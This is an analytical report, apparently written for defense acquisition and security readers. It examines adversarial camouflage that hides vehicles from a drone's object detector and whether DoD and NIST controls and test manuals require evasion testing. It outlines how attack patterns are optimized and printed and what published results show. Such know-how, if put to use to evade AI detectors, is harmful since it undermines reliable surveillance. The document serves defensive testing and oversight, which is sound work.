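A crew can hide a truck under ordinary netting without knowing anything about machine learning. An attacker who has the detector's weights, or a copy trained on the detector's outputs, can also use a computer to design the disguise.

The attacker first chooses which error to cause. A detector gives each possible box a score for how likely it is to contain an object, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. To remove a box, the attacker only has to lower its score below that threshold. Making the detector label a truck as something harmless is harder. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of uncrewed boats, a hull pattern hid some boats from a camera's detector but never caused it to give a hostile boat a harmless label.

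Next comes optimization. A program pastes a pattern onto vehicles in many images, runs the detector, changes the pattern's colors slightly to lower the scores, and repeats this perhaps thousands of times. A pattern that works in one photograph may well fail in the next, so the program also varies the angle, size and brightness at random. Let x be an image, T a random change of angle, size and light, and s the detector's highest score for the vehicle. The program looks for the pattern P that minimizes

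the average of s(x with T(P) pasted on the vehicle), over many x and T.

The attacker then has to print the result. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes three limits. A printer can't reproduce every color, the pattern has to fit on a flat panel of the vehicle, and a camera high above can't resolve fine detail. A decal two meters wide is only about 36 pixels across when each pixel covers 5.6 centimeters of ground. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) accounts for printing during optimization by penalizing unprintable colors and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.

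These demands greatly weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared patterns on 24 images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they fitted a pattern to one image and allowed it any colors, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. When a single printable pattern had to work for every vehicle, altitude and position, that figure fell to 3%. A picture of a fooled model may therefore show a pattern that works only in that picture.

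### Through the interface or through the lens

In digital evasion, the attacker changes the image after the camera has captured it, which requires access to the system. The drone runs its detector on board, before it transmits the video, so someone who tampered with the radio link could delete a box from the operator's screen but couldn't fool the detector. To do that, an attacker would have to get into the onboard computer or its connection to the camera, and an intruder who got that far would have simpler ways to cause harm. The program's server for searching old recordings is more exposed, because anyone who can edit a recording can alter it pixel by pixel. Access controls, encryption and integrity checks help against digital evasion.

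Physical evasion reaches the model through the camera lens, from outside the authorization boundary. The disguise must survive printing, weather, distance and the camera's processing, but the attacker doesn't need to defeat any security controls.

### The Tailoring Guide's remedy

DoD lists both "Evade Model" and "Physical Environment Access" among the threats to deployed systems. It took the list from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, where the second phrase means that an attacker can influence the place where a system collects its data, which for the drone is the road. DoD's controls for deployed systems better fit another reading of the phrase, that someone gets into the server room. The only two controls from the physical protection (PE) family are PE-2, on who may enter a facility, and PE-10, on emergency shutoff.

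The remedy for both threats is the same set of six measures that DoD gives for all the others. Applied to the drone, they would have these effects:

| Measure | What it does on the drone | Effect on altered video | Effect on netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration control | Prevents unapproved changes to software and settings | Makes it harder to install code that alters frames | None, unless the program approves a more sensitive setting |
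| Identification | Makes operators and devices prove who they are | Keeps out many intruders | None, because the crew never logs in |
| Cryptography | Encrypts storage and the radio link | Protects recordings and transmissions | None; the operator receives an accurate picture of the netting |
| Contingency planning | Lets the unit go back to watching video unaided | Helps once someone notices the attack | Helps once someone notices the attack |
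| Scanning | Finds known flaws in software | Closes some ways in | None |
| Monitoring | Records activity and raises alerts | May reveal the intruder | Little, unless another source reveals the truck |

DoD explains that a secure environment mitigates threats from "duplicating, degrading, or altering the AI system". The truck's crew does none of these things to the system. DoD's passage on threats to deployed models also omits evasion, although it mentions bias, drift, poisoning, vulnerable code libraries and configuration errors.

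Configuring a detector differently could make it somewhat harder to evade. Shrestha and colleagues illustrate successful attacks in which the vehicles' detection scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49. A threshold of 0.4 would have kept those detections on the screen, but it would also have caused more false alarms elsewhere. Configuration control only ensures that nobody changes the threshold without approval. To set it well, the program would need to know how disguises affect the scores.

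Monitoring is harder to apply. DoD lists evasion again as a threat in the monitoring phase, and its remedy is strong monitoring, which it says detects deviations from a model's expected behavior. But a detector that misses a truck produces the same output as one that looks at an empty road, so there may be no deviation to detect. In its draft text for SI-4(2), on real-time analysis, NIST also expects automated tools to identify attempts at evasion. This is realistic when an attacker sends a server thousands of slightly different pictures, but much less so when a crew puts up netting once.

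A second source of information would help. In the boat study, radar still tracked boats that the camera's detector missed, so a radar track with no matching camera detection is a warning. The drone has only a camera. Woo and Lee suggest checking detections across successive frames, so the program could flag a truck that lost its box while still in the picture. That wouldn't reveal a truck that its crew had hidden before the drone arrived.

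Outside its tables, DoD mentions human responsibility for how people use the system as one more mitigation for deployed models. This may do more for the patrol than all six measures if the operator watches the whole road and not just the boxes. But DoD calls it an ethical principle and connects no control or test to it.

### Input validation, known states and quality metrics

In MITRE's SAFE-AI report, Kressel and colleagues list three controls for evasion: AC-2(12), on unusual account activity; AC-4(15), on detecting unsanctioned information; and SI-10, on input validation. They assign all three to the software platform and none to the model. They acknowledge that carefully crafted input is "difficult to prevent", and give the example of a tax form that reaches the system without passing a human gatekeeper. The drone's situation is similar, since nobody inspects the trucks before they appear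 on camera.

As written, SI-10 checks only the form of an input, so it could reject corrupted or altered video but would pass a sharp picture of a truck under netting. A program could extend the control with a filter that looks for suspicious patterns, and researchers have built several. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable patterns may be harder for some filters to find because the patterns contain less fine detail, but they tested none of these filters.

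SI-10(3) requires the organization to verify that the system behaves in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid inputs. If the program counted a deliberately disguised vehicle as an invalid input, it would have to test how the detector responds to one. That reading is strained, because an image of a disguised vehicle is still a valid image. Even under that reading, a detector that missed every truck under netting could still satisfy the control, as long as that behavior was predictable and documented.

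**SC-24** requires the system to fail to a known state when any of the listed failures occurs. It suits a lost radio link, after which the drone flies home. When the detector misses a truck, nothing on board registers a failure, so the drone continues its patrol. SC-24 doesn't keep the crew away from anything or include a test of the model, so it gets none of the three grades for evasion.

**SA-15(1)** requires the developer to define quality metrics at the start of development and provide evidence of meeting them. In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST suggests the metrics can serve as benchmarks for resilience against "known attack types". It adds that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the organization's defined metrics. SA-15(1) is one of four sample controls in the outline that carry NIST's identifier for evasion. SI-10 and SI-10(3) appear only on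 a list of further candidates, without draft text.

| Control | Does DoD list it for models? | Is it in NIST's moderate baseline? | Grade for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | Yes, in deployment | Yes | Protects access, against altered video only |
| SI-10(3), predictable behavior | Yes, in deployment | No | Allows testing, on a strained reading |
| SC-24, fail in known state | Yes, in development and deployment | No | None |
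| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | No | Allows testing |

NIST's sentence about deployment appears only in the draft discussion, so it isn't a requirement, though it would be a strong one. The drone program would probably have to add SA-15(1) through tailoring. It should do so before it signs the contract, because the control concerns metrics that the developer sets at the beginning. If the program adds the control after the contractor has delivered the detector, it will miss most of the benefit.

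The organization also sets the metric. "Finds at least 90% of vehicles in clean images" would satisfy SA-15(1), and the drone's detector meets it. Even a metric for evasion leaves the program two choices, which are the set D of disguises to test and the share r that the detector must still find. The detector passes if

R_D ≥ r.

If the program removes disguises from D, R_D can only rise or stay the same. If D contains only the option of leaving the vehicle undisguised, R_D equals the clean figure of 0.90. An official who reads that the detector met its evasion metric should therefore check D before r. If the security plan specifies both D and r, SA-15(1) requires testing.

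### What recent experiments have found

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had further trained on overhead pictures of cars, assuming the attacker knew everything about it. They report mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses vehicles or draws wrong boxes. It was 56.22% on clean images, 5.98% with an optimized pattern pasted digitally on the cars' roofs, and 20.01% with a random pattern in the same place. About 72% of the drop therefore came from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee give more credit to the optimization, and their other measure supports them. The optimized pattern lowered the detector's scores by 72.59% on average, against 29.06% for the random one.

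Shrestha and colleagues ran a similar comparison in computer simulations, using printable roof decals against four detectors. Depending on the detector, the optimized decals hid 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles it had found without them. Decals of the same size without the optimized pattern hid 1.1% to 4.9%. The optimization added no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector. Shrestha and colleagues set stricter printing limits than Woo and Lee and used one decal against several models, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

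Their decals did better against segmentation models, but only from close by. With the camera nearly overhead, the attack on one model succeeded 69.1% of the time at altitudes of 19 to 30 meters and 3.6% of the time at 50 to 63 meters. It also weakened as the camera tilted away from vertical, and never succeeded beyond 60 degrees. The pattern covers fewer pixels from farther away, so a drone that zooms in on a truck may restore some of the detail the attacker needs.

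In the study of boats, the attacker's knowledge mattered most. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the hull pattern hid 6 of 33 boats (18%) from a small model and 8 of 35 (23%) from a large one. It hid only 5% to 8% of boats from a model of a different design that the attacker had not used. This is another reason to test the drone's detector as if the enemy had its weights. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, so bad conditions don't always favor the defender, although glare can also hide a boat without the pattern.

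Physical tests mostly suggest that attacks weaken outside controlled conditions. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Hartnett and colleagues printed patterns to attack overhead detectors and found the attack substantially harder than in earlier settings. Woo and Lee report that patterns laid around a car worked best digitally, while patterns on the roof worked better outdoors, where small errors in placement and viewpoint matter more. A program that tested only digitally could therefore have focused on the wrong pattern. In outdoor footage from about 40 and 60 meters, the roof patterns reduced the detector's score to between 20% and 75% of its usual value. These percentages are not detection rates, since a detector can still mark a car when its score is halved. Woo and Lee credit the table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements appear to be several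 years old.

Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed these from distances that corresponded to real altitudes. In the 21 usable pairs of photographs, the decal never hid a vehicle. That is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no success in 21 attempts would be

(1 − p)^21,

which is 5% when p is 0.133. The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of about 13%, and the simulated rate was 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need on the order of 100 pairs to tell a rate like that from zero, and warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. Toy vehicles are common in this research. For its "real-world" tests, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at a scale of 1:24.

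These experiments can't supply R_D for the drone because their results range from almost no effect to a near-total loss of precision, depending on the model, the distance and what the attacker knows. The aerial studies also used patterns on or beside a vehicle, but a crew with netting can cover the whole truck. A detector that resists every roof decal might still fail against a large piece of ordinary netting, and only a test of that detector would show whether it does.

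### Whether evasion belongs to tactics

A commander might object that evasion is just camouflage. Units already deal with camouflage by flying lower, approaching from another side or sending a scout, and the military still issues binoculars even though netting defeats them. A test finished in March won't cover netting the enemy adopts in June, and the authorizing official specializes in security risk and may know very little about concealment. The experiments partly support this objection. If covering a roof with almost anything produces much of the effect, the enemy may not need machine learning, and a detector has much the same problem as any other observer.

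The objection is right that the unit should respond, since an authorizing official can't choose the drone's route and a control can't keep up with an inventive enemy. But a unit can only adapt its tactics to a weakness it knows about. Soldiers have a good sense of how netting affects what they can see, but not of how it affects a detector, which may miss a truck that any person would notice and find one that a person would overlook. Unless someone has measured which disguises work and from what height, the unit can't tell whether flying lower would help.

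Copies of one model also fail together. Suppose a disguise hides a truck from any single observer, human or drone, 30% of the time. Two people looking independently will both miss it 9% of the time. Two drones with the same weights that fly the same route will tend to miss the same trucks, so the figure for them could stay close to 30%, and a commander who sends a second drone to check the first may gain very little.

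Researchers are already designing such patterns for military use. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds them from a fixed set of colors so that they resemble ordinary camouflage. The paper offers the method for future decoys and as a digital tool that defense organizations can use to probe their own detectors, and it explicitly makes no claim that the method works in the field. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones. Earlier patterns were easy for people to notice, so an alert operator would have a chance to spot a brightly patterned truck that the detector had missed. *VFACamou* aims to deceive human observers as well, and reports much lower detection rates on several detectors. If such patterns also work on vehicles in the field, an operator watching the video will be a weaker safeguard than today.

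It therefore makes sense to leave the response to commanders and use the authorization to make sure they have the measurements. The official can require that someone try to hide vehicles from the detector before the drone flies, and that the unit learn how often the hiding worked. The official doesn't have to require that the detector defeat camouflage, since the army doesn't require this of binoculars either.

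## Testing the model and getting the results into the package

The simplest way to find out how often an enemy could hide a truck from the drone is to fly it over disguised trucks. The security assessor who examines the drone for its authorization won't normally do this. The department's test organizations might, but they work under separate rules, which require such a test only for some systems.

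### What an assessor normally runs

Most of an assessor's technical evidence comes from vulnerability scans, configuration checklists, code analysis and penetration tests. Each can reveal something that matters for a model, usually a way for an intruder to reach it.

A vulnerability scanner might find that a flaw in the library that loads the detector lets a doctored model file take over the onboard computer. The program should fix that flaw, but a clean scan doesn't show how netting affects the detector. The Tailoring Guide calls for a new scan whenever a program adds a model to a system, and directs system owners to a DoD catalog of AI scanning tools. Some such tools may probe how a model behaves, but the assessor should ask what the tool tried before treating its result as a test of the detector.

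Administrators use DoD's configuration checklists, called Security Technical Implementation Guides, to set up products safely. The examples that DoD gives for AI systems cover applications, proxy servers and operating systems. They can help an assessor find an insecure setting on the ground station, but they don't give a safe value for the score below which the detector discards a box.

Code analysis tools look for mistakes in source code. The code that resizes each video frame could well contain one, but these tools can't check the detector's weights, which aren't source code.

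In a penetration test, skilled people try to break into the system. Because they can improvise, they are more likely than a scanner to notice that someone could fool the model. Even so, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the testers look only for familiar application flaws and never try altered inputs. Meanwhile, a safety board approves the machine's mechanical parts without considering that an adversarial patch could make it move dangerously. Both groups find the system acceptable and miss the weakness. Kapusta and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and don't count how often it happens, but several of them work for the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and are well placed to know.

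The model is run again after administrators fix a serious flaw in its host, because DoD wants data scientists to check that the fix hasn't harmed the model. Ordinary images are enough for this check.

### Grading the four testing controls

**RA-5** requires the organization to scan for vulnerabilities, analyze the results and correct what it finds. NIST's draft text for predictive AI extends this to machine learning libraries and model files, and recommends scanning at deployment and after significant changes to the model. The entry doesn't include NIST's identifier for evasion. RA-5 helps close routes an intruder could use to reach the detector.

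**CA-8**, the control on penetration testing, allows testing. NIST selects it for high-impact systems, so it will probably be in the baseline for the drone, which has a high integrity rating.

**SA-11(2)** requires the developer to model threats and analyze vulnerabilities, both during development and in later testing. The program specifies the threats to assume, the methods to use, the depth of the work and the criteria that the evidence must meet. DoD lists evasion as a threat, so an assessor could fairly ask why a contractor's threat model omits it. NIST also marks its draft entry for the control as relevant to evasion, and expects developers to track vulnerabilities in the model and its data. But SA-11(2) allows testing against such threats without requiring it, so a contractor could write "the enemy may use netting" in a spreadsheet, rate the risk as moderate and never test the model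 on a disguised truck.

**SA-11(5)** requires the developer to carry out penetration tests at a depth and under constraints that the program sets. Under NIST's discussion, testers may have full knowledge of the product, which for a detector would mean having the weights. The stated aim is to find implementation errors, configuration faults and other operational weaknesses, and a learned weakness fits only the last of these.

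| Control | On DoD's lists for models? | Grade for the model's weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Deployment and monitoring | Protects access |
| CA-8, penetration testing | Development only | Allows testing |
| SA-11(2), threat modeling and vulnerability analysis | Development only | Allows testing |
| SA-11(5), penetration testing by the developer | No | Allows testing |

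Of the four, only RA-5 is on DoD's lists for a system in use, and the scanning it requires reveals the least about a model. A program that follows the lists might have someone attack the detector in the contractor's laboratory and never repeat the attack on the aircraft, where the camera, height and light are different. NIST may eventually help, since it names CA-8 and SA-11(5) as candidates for its overlay, but it has not drafted text for either.

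### Whether the wording is already broad enough

A program manager could object that new rules are unnecessary. NIST wrote these controls in general language so that they would fit technologies it couldn't foresee. CA-8 applies to any component, including the detector. NIST usually defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, whether or not a programmer made a mistake. On this view, a good test plan is enough. The program could write one this week, while NIST's overlays won't be finished before 2027. A control that listed particular attacks would also soon be out of date.

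The argument is right about what the controls permit. The text of CA-8 allows an assessor to include a disguised truck in a penetration test, and an authorizing official could require it when approving the assessment plan.

It is much weaker as a prediction of what will happen. Under the assessment procedure for CA-8, assessors only check whether the organization tested what it named, as often as it said it would, so a report on the ground station's network is still enough. In its discussion of CA-8, NIST expects penetration testers to have expertise in the security of networks, operating systems or applications. Someone with that training may not know how to compute a pattern that lowers a detector's scores. Carroll's finding that assessment staff rarely combine the relevant kinds of expertise suggests that few programs will have someone else on staff who does.

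A test against netting also costs more than a network test, because it needs vehicles, a range, flight hours and good weather rather than a few people with laptops. When a schedule slips, the program will cut work it isn't required to do.

Broad wording is therefore enough for an official who already wants the test, but it does little to help one who hasn't thought of it. The program can fix this by filling in the blanks in the controls. For SA-11(2), it could add an acceptance criterion requiring the developer's evidence to include the share of disguised vehicles the detector found in a test where the attackers had the weights. An assessor who found no such figure would then have to record a deficiency.

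### The separate rules for test and evaluation

The department also tests its systems for reasons that have little to do with authorizations. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix problems while they can still change the design. Operational and live fire testing take place in realistic conditions.

DoDI 5000.89, from November 2020, once governed developmental, operational, and live fire testing. DoDI 5000.98 replaced it for operational and live fire testing on 9 December 2024 (DoD, 2024), but DoDI 5000.89 still governs developmental testing. A program office can easily cite the wrong instruction, because reference pages such as the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* have cited DoDI 5000.89 for live fire testing.

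**Autonomous weapons.** The January 2023 version of DoDD 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which must work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. Netting on a truck is one such countermeasure. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the reconnaissance drone. It would very likely apply if the unit later armed the drone and used the detector to select targets.

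**Operational and live fire testing.** The strongest requirement in any of these texts is in DoDM 5000.101, the manual for AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024). It says live fire testing of these systems must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." It defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results, which clearly includes disguising a truck. It defines extraction oddly, as retrieving information from data with AI techniques rather than stealing a model. Testers who want to copy the detector through queries could more safely rely on "interrogation", which covers querying a system to obtain information.

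The drone may never undergo live fire testing, however. DAU describes this testing as mandatory for "covered systems" and for munition and missile programs, with the main emphasis on user casualties. Federal law defines covered systems largely as major systems with features that protect their users in combat, and a small uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to protect. The program should ask the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation whether the drone is covered, and read the general procedures for live fire testing in DoDM 5000.99 (DoD, 2024).

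DoD is less demanding about operational testing. Tests of the model itself "may include" its performance under adversarial attack. Robustness to adversarial inputs is also listed in brackets, with accuracy and recall, as an example of what testers might measure. A drone program could satisfy these passages with a thorough test on undisguised vehicles. An operational tester could still argue that any realistic environment includes an enemy who hides vehicles, so a test without one isn't operational. That argument would probably lead to tests with ordinary camouflage netting, but perhaps not with a pattern computed from the detector's weights.

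Two other rules in the manual would improve any attack test. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they don't share with the developers, so the contractor can't train the detector to pass. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on different hardware. If the contractor shrinks the detector to fit the onboard computer, testers should attack the smaller version. The manual is meant for models like this detector, which is trained on labeled images, and doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning.

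**Cyber developmental testing.** The newest text, DoWM 5000.103, took effect on 25 February 2026. It requires components to carry out cyber developmental testing before every authorization decision under the Risk Management Framework (DoW, 2026). This applies to all of the department's systems, including the drone.

The manual is much weaker on what to test. A cyber working group maps the parts of a system that an enemy could attack, using a table of examples. For AI, DoW tells the group to "consider" poisoning, model extraction, and "susceptibility of altered analytics and other attacks", but doesn't name evasion. A second table describes 26 types of test, from bug bounties to supply chain testing, and none is a test of a learned model. The nearest is threat hunting, in which testers may feed a system automatically generated inputs to set off hidden triggers. Someone could adapt that to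 look for the orange-square backdoor, although the passage is about software. The manual describes penetration testing as a simulated attack on a computer system, which doesn't suggest physical tests such as using a man with a net.

A determined working group could still get the detector tested. The group has to rank components by how their failure would affect the mission, and it should include AI experts where appropriate. Once a component is in the plan, testers may not drop it just because they know it will fail. This rule matters for a detector because a contractor who has seen it fail against netting will have a strong incentive to suggest testing something else.

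**Guidance.** DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advisory. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods. The CDAO issues guidance and best practices on testing AI and helps develop common tools. It has worked under the same under secretary as the developmental testers since at least February 2026. Its material can help a tester design an attack on the drone, but an assessor can't record a deficiency just because the program ignored that material.

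| Text | What it demands for attacks on a model | Does it bind the drone program? |
|---|---|---|
| DoDD 3000.09 | Realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | No, while the drone is unarmed |
| DoDI 5000.89 | Cybersecurity testing in general | Yes |
| DoDM 5000.101, live fire testing | Must include evasion and poisoning | Only if the drone needs live fire testing |
| DoDM 5000.101, operational testing | May include adversarial attacks | Yes, but the choice is open |
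| DoWM 5000.103 | Must test before authorization; must "consider" poisoning and extraction | Yes |
| Guidebooks and CDAO guidance | Describe methods | No |

### How results reach the authorizing official

The new cyber testing manual provides the clearest way to get test results into the authorization package. Program managers must give the authorizing official all current cyber developmental test results for every ATO decision. DoW also has programs combine these results with the security assessment report, the risk assessment and the plan of action and milestones. Findings not classed as deficiencies still go into the database that supports the authorization.

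The rules that guarantee delivery of test results to the authorizing official and the rules that require an evasion test are in different manuals. The drone program must give the official its cyber test results, but those tests need not include evasion. If the drone underwent live fire testing, the test would have to include evasion, but DoD doesn't list the official among the report's recipients. DoW partly addresses this by requiring program managers to pass on the results of cyber operational tests as well, though someone would still have to agree that a flight over disguised trucks was a cyber test.

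Under the Tailoring Guide, DoD wants the model's own test results in the package whether or not anyone calls them cybersecurity results. This is guidance, but a program can cite it to include evasion test results without first settling the argument over what kind of test it was.

### Who could run the test

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 and wound it down in 2024. GARD looked for defenses against deceptive inputs and for better ways to evaluate them. Its researchers built Armory, a platform for running attacks and defenses under the same conditions, and contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A drone program could use these tools today to repeat known attacks more easily, but someone would still have to choose an attack that suits trucks, netting and a moving camera.

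DARPA's later program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025. It aims to build an exemplary AI red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would, and to have it assess battlefield systems in operational exercises. Because SABER covers autonomous ground and air vehicles, it is far more relevant to the drone than most research on fooling classifiers. But it is a research program, and one team can't examine every system that needs an authorization. A drone program also can't use a result for another detector as evidence about its own.

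The CDAO has tried red-teaming with large groups of volunteers. In a pilot on chatbots for military medicine, reported in January 2025, more than 200 participants produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. Clinicians can find faults in a chatbot by typing questions, but attacking a vehicle detector takes people who can compute patterns, print them and put them on trucks.

Such people are probably scarce. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) cites an annual report in which the Pentagon's top weapons testers said they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major systems against AI and other emerging technologies. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous government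 staff. The military services' own agencies run most operational tests, so the cut fell mainly on oversight. The cut still matters here because the office decides which systems need live fire testing and wrote the manual that requires evasion tests.

By February 2026, DoW's planning rules told programs to budget for "low-supply but high-demand" cyber test teams. The phrase covers cyber testers in general, and those who can also attack a vision model must be a small fraction of them. A program that waits until the final assessment to ask for such a team may not get one.

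### The drone's attack test

Suppose the drone program does get a team. (The test and its numbers are invented, like the drone.) The team uses the detector's weights to design a printed pattern and attaches copies to 60 vehicles on a range. The drone flies over and finds 21 of them, a detection rate of 21/60 = 0.35.

With only 60 vehicles, the true rate for this pattern could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of vehicles and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

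[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.35 and n = 60, this gives about 0.24 to 0.48. Even the upper end is far below the detector's 0.90 on clean images, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop.

The interval assumes that the 60 results are independent. If the team had only 20 trucks and flew over each one three times, the detector would tend to miss a truck again if it had missed it once. In the worst case, the three flights over each truck would give the same result, and the test would contain only 20 independent observations, of which seven were successes. The rate would still be 0.35, but the interval would widen to about 0.18 to 0.57. A test report therefore has to give the number of different vehicles as well as the number of sightings.

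The drop might also have causes other than the pattern, such as worse light on the range than in the clean images. To check for this, the team should fly over the same vehicles without the pattern. If the clean rate held, the drone would find about 54 of the 60, and the pattern would have hidden about 33 of those. The team should also test plain panels of the same size, because in some of the published experiments covering part of a vehicle accounted for much of the drop in detection. If plain panels hide nearly as many trucks, the enemy doesn't need the model's weights to hide them, and protecting the weights will help less than the program hoped.

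### Why one attack can't stand for the strongest

The result of 0.35 applies to one pattern. An official wants to know how well the detector performs against the best disguise the enemy could choose, and its score against that disguise could be much lower.

Let F(i, d) be 1 if the detector finds vehicle i under disguise d, and 0 if it misses it. For N vehicles and the tested pattern P, the measured rate is

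R_P = (1/N) Σ F(i, P).

The share that the detector finds whatever the crews do is

R_D = (1/N) Σ min F(i, d), taking the minimum for each vehicle over all d in D.

P is one of the disguises in D, so the minimum for a vehicle can never exceed F(i, P), and

R_D ≤ R_P.

Ignoring sampling error, the test lowers the upper bound on R_D from the clean figure of 0.90 to 0.35, but it doesn't provide a lower bound. Suppose the team tries a second pattern and the drone again finds 21 of 60 vehicles, but it finds only eight of them under both patterns. If each crew used whichever pattern hid its own vehicle better, the drone would find eight of 60, or 0.13. The detector would then do far worse against crews who can choose than the 0.35 it scored in each test. Crews with a captured copy of the detector could make that choice before leaving camp.

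A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If the drone had found 54 of the 60 patterned vehicles, the official would know only that this pattern failed to hide them. The detector might be robust, or the team might have had only two days, a poor printer and no access to the model's weights. No team could test every pattern. A gray panel of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10^24,082 versions, not counting netting, mud or branches.

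Testers can search hard for the worst case and report how hard they searched. DoW wants test plans to cover an adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action". For the drone, the most likely is ordinary netting, and the most dangerous is probably a disguise optimized on captured weights. The program should test both. If the detection rate is still falling as the team tries more designs, the true worst-case rate is probably well below the latest figure. If hundreds of further designs barely change it, the team may be near the limit for patterns of that kind, though a different kind of disguise could still do better.

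Searching creates a statistical trap of its own. Suppose a team tries ten patterns on six vehicles each, and the detector's true rate against every one of them is 0.5. The chance that it finds at most one of the six under a given pattern is 7/64, or 11%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten patterns is

1 − (57/64)^10 ≈ 0.69.

The team would then probably announce that a pattern is devastating when it is no better than the others. It should choose the most promising pattern in a first round of tests, then measure that pattern in a second round on new vehicles. The figure of 0.35 deserves more trust if the team chose the pattern before flying over those 60 vehicles.

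These details need to reach the authorizing official, but a busy program office may shorten the test report to "adversarial testing complete" before putting it in the package. The package entry should identify the exact version of the detector, preferably by its cryptographic hash, and give the counts and the interval, the results for undisguised vehicles and plain panels, and the drone's heights and the lighting conditions. It should state what the attackers knew, how long they searched and which disguises they tried. It should also list the disguises they didn't try, because the enemy could use those.

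## Making the authorization decision

The drone's authorizing official now has a package that documents a known weakness. The detector finds 90% of ordinary vehicles but found only 21 of 60 (35%) that carried a printed pattern. (The drone's numbers are still invented.) No control or instruction sets a passing score for such a test, so the official has to decide whether the unit may fly with this detector, and for what purposes.

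### What the official can do

Denying authorization goes too far here, though it is the simplest response. The authorization covers the whole aircraft and its ground station, so a denial over the detector would also ground a camera and a radio link that work well. It would be more sensible for the official to have the program switch off the detector and to authorize the rest. Denial makes more sense when the detector is the only reason to fly, or when its mistakes could kill someone before anyone could catch them.

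The official can also restrict the mission, for instance by letting the unit use the drone to look for convoys but not to declare a road safe, or attach conditions such as a deadline for another test. The system owner must follow the directions in the authorization documents, and the program manager must enforce them, but neither commands the patrol that acts on the drone's reports. The Department of Defense therefore has officials coordinate with operational commanders when a security risk affects an operational requirement. Until the commander agrees to it, a rule about what a patrol leader may conclude from the drone's reports has little effect.

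Accepting the weakness without restrictions is reasonable if nobody has a motive to hide, such as when a unit counts its own vehicles on a training range. Even then, DoDI 8510.01 requires the official to tell operators about the possible effects of any remaining risk. If the system's risk level is "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of the military service or agency must also review the case before the official signs, and must record agreement or disagreement. A program in a hurry therefore has a motive to call the risk moderate, and the official should ask how the program reached that rating from a detection rate of 0.35.

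None of these decisions is final, because the official may downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time if the risk warrants it.

### A plan built for corrections

The official can also have the program enter the weakness in its plan of action and milestones. DoD's Tailoring Guide requires programs to use this plan to track and close any risk that tailoring leaves unmitigated. That works well for a missing software patch, because someone can install the patch and confirm the fix with a scan.

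Suppose the drone program writes "detector misses vehicles with printed pattern" in its plan and lists retraining as the correction, due 30 June. The contractor adds pictures of the pattern to the training set, the new detector finds 54 of 60 patterned vehicles, and the program closes the entry. The official now sees no open entries in the plan, although nobody has tried a different pattern on the new detector. If crews can change the pattern or try something else, the new detector may find hardly more of their vehicles than the old one did.

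The program could instead write "an enemy can hide vehicles from the detector". That would be more honest, but the program couldn't set a realistic completion date. The entry would stay overdue for years, and reviewers would learn to skip it.

DoD allows for findings that a program can't fix. If a serious scan finding remains before deployment, the official can either refuse to authorize the system or authorize it and justify the decision in the plan, noting the "residual risks that cannot be remediated". DoD wrote this about scans, but a program could reasonably treat the result of an attack test the same way.

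It would be clearer to record the tasks and the weakness in separate documents. The plan can list tasks that someone can finish, such as a second attack test, a warning on the operator's screen, or software that flags a vehicle whose box disappears between frames. The weakness belongs in the authorization decision document as a risk the official accepts, with the measured rate and a review date. Closing an entry in the plan would then show that someone had finished the task, without implying that the detector was now hard to fool.

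### Twenty vehicles on a road

Suppose the drone flies over a road with N vehicles, of which M carry the pattern. With R as the detection rate for ordinary vehicles and R_P as the rate for patterned ones, the drone misses on average

(N − M)(1 − R) + M(1 − R_P).

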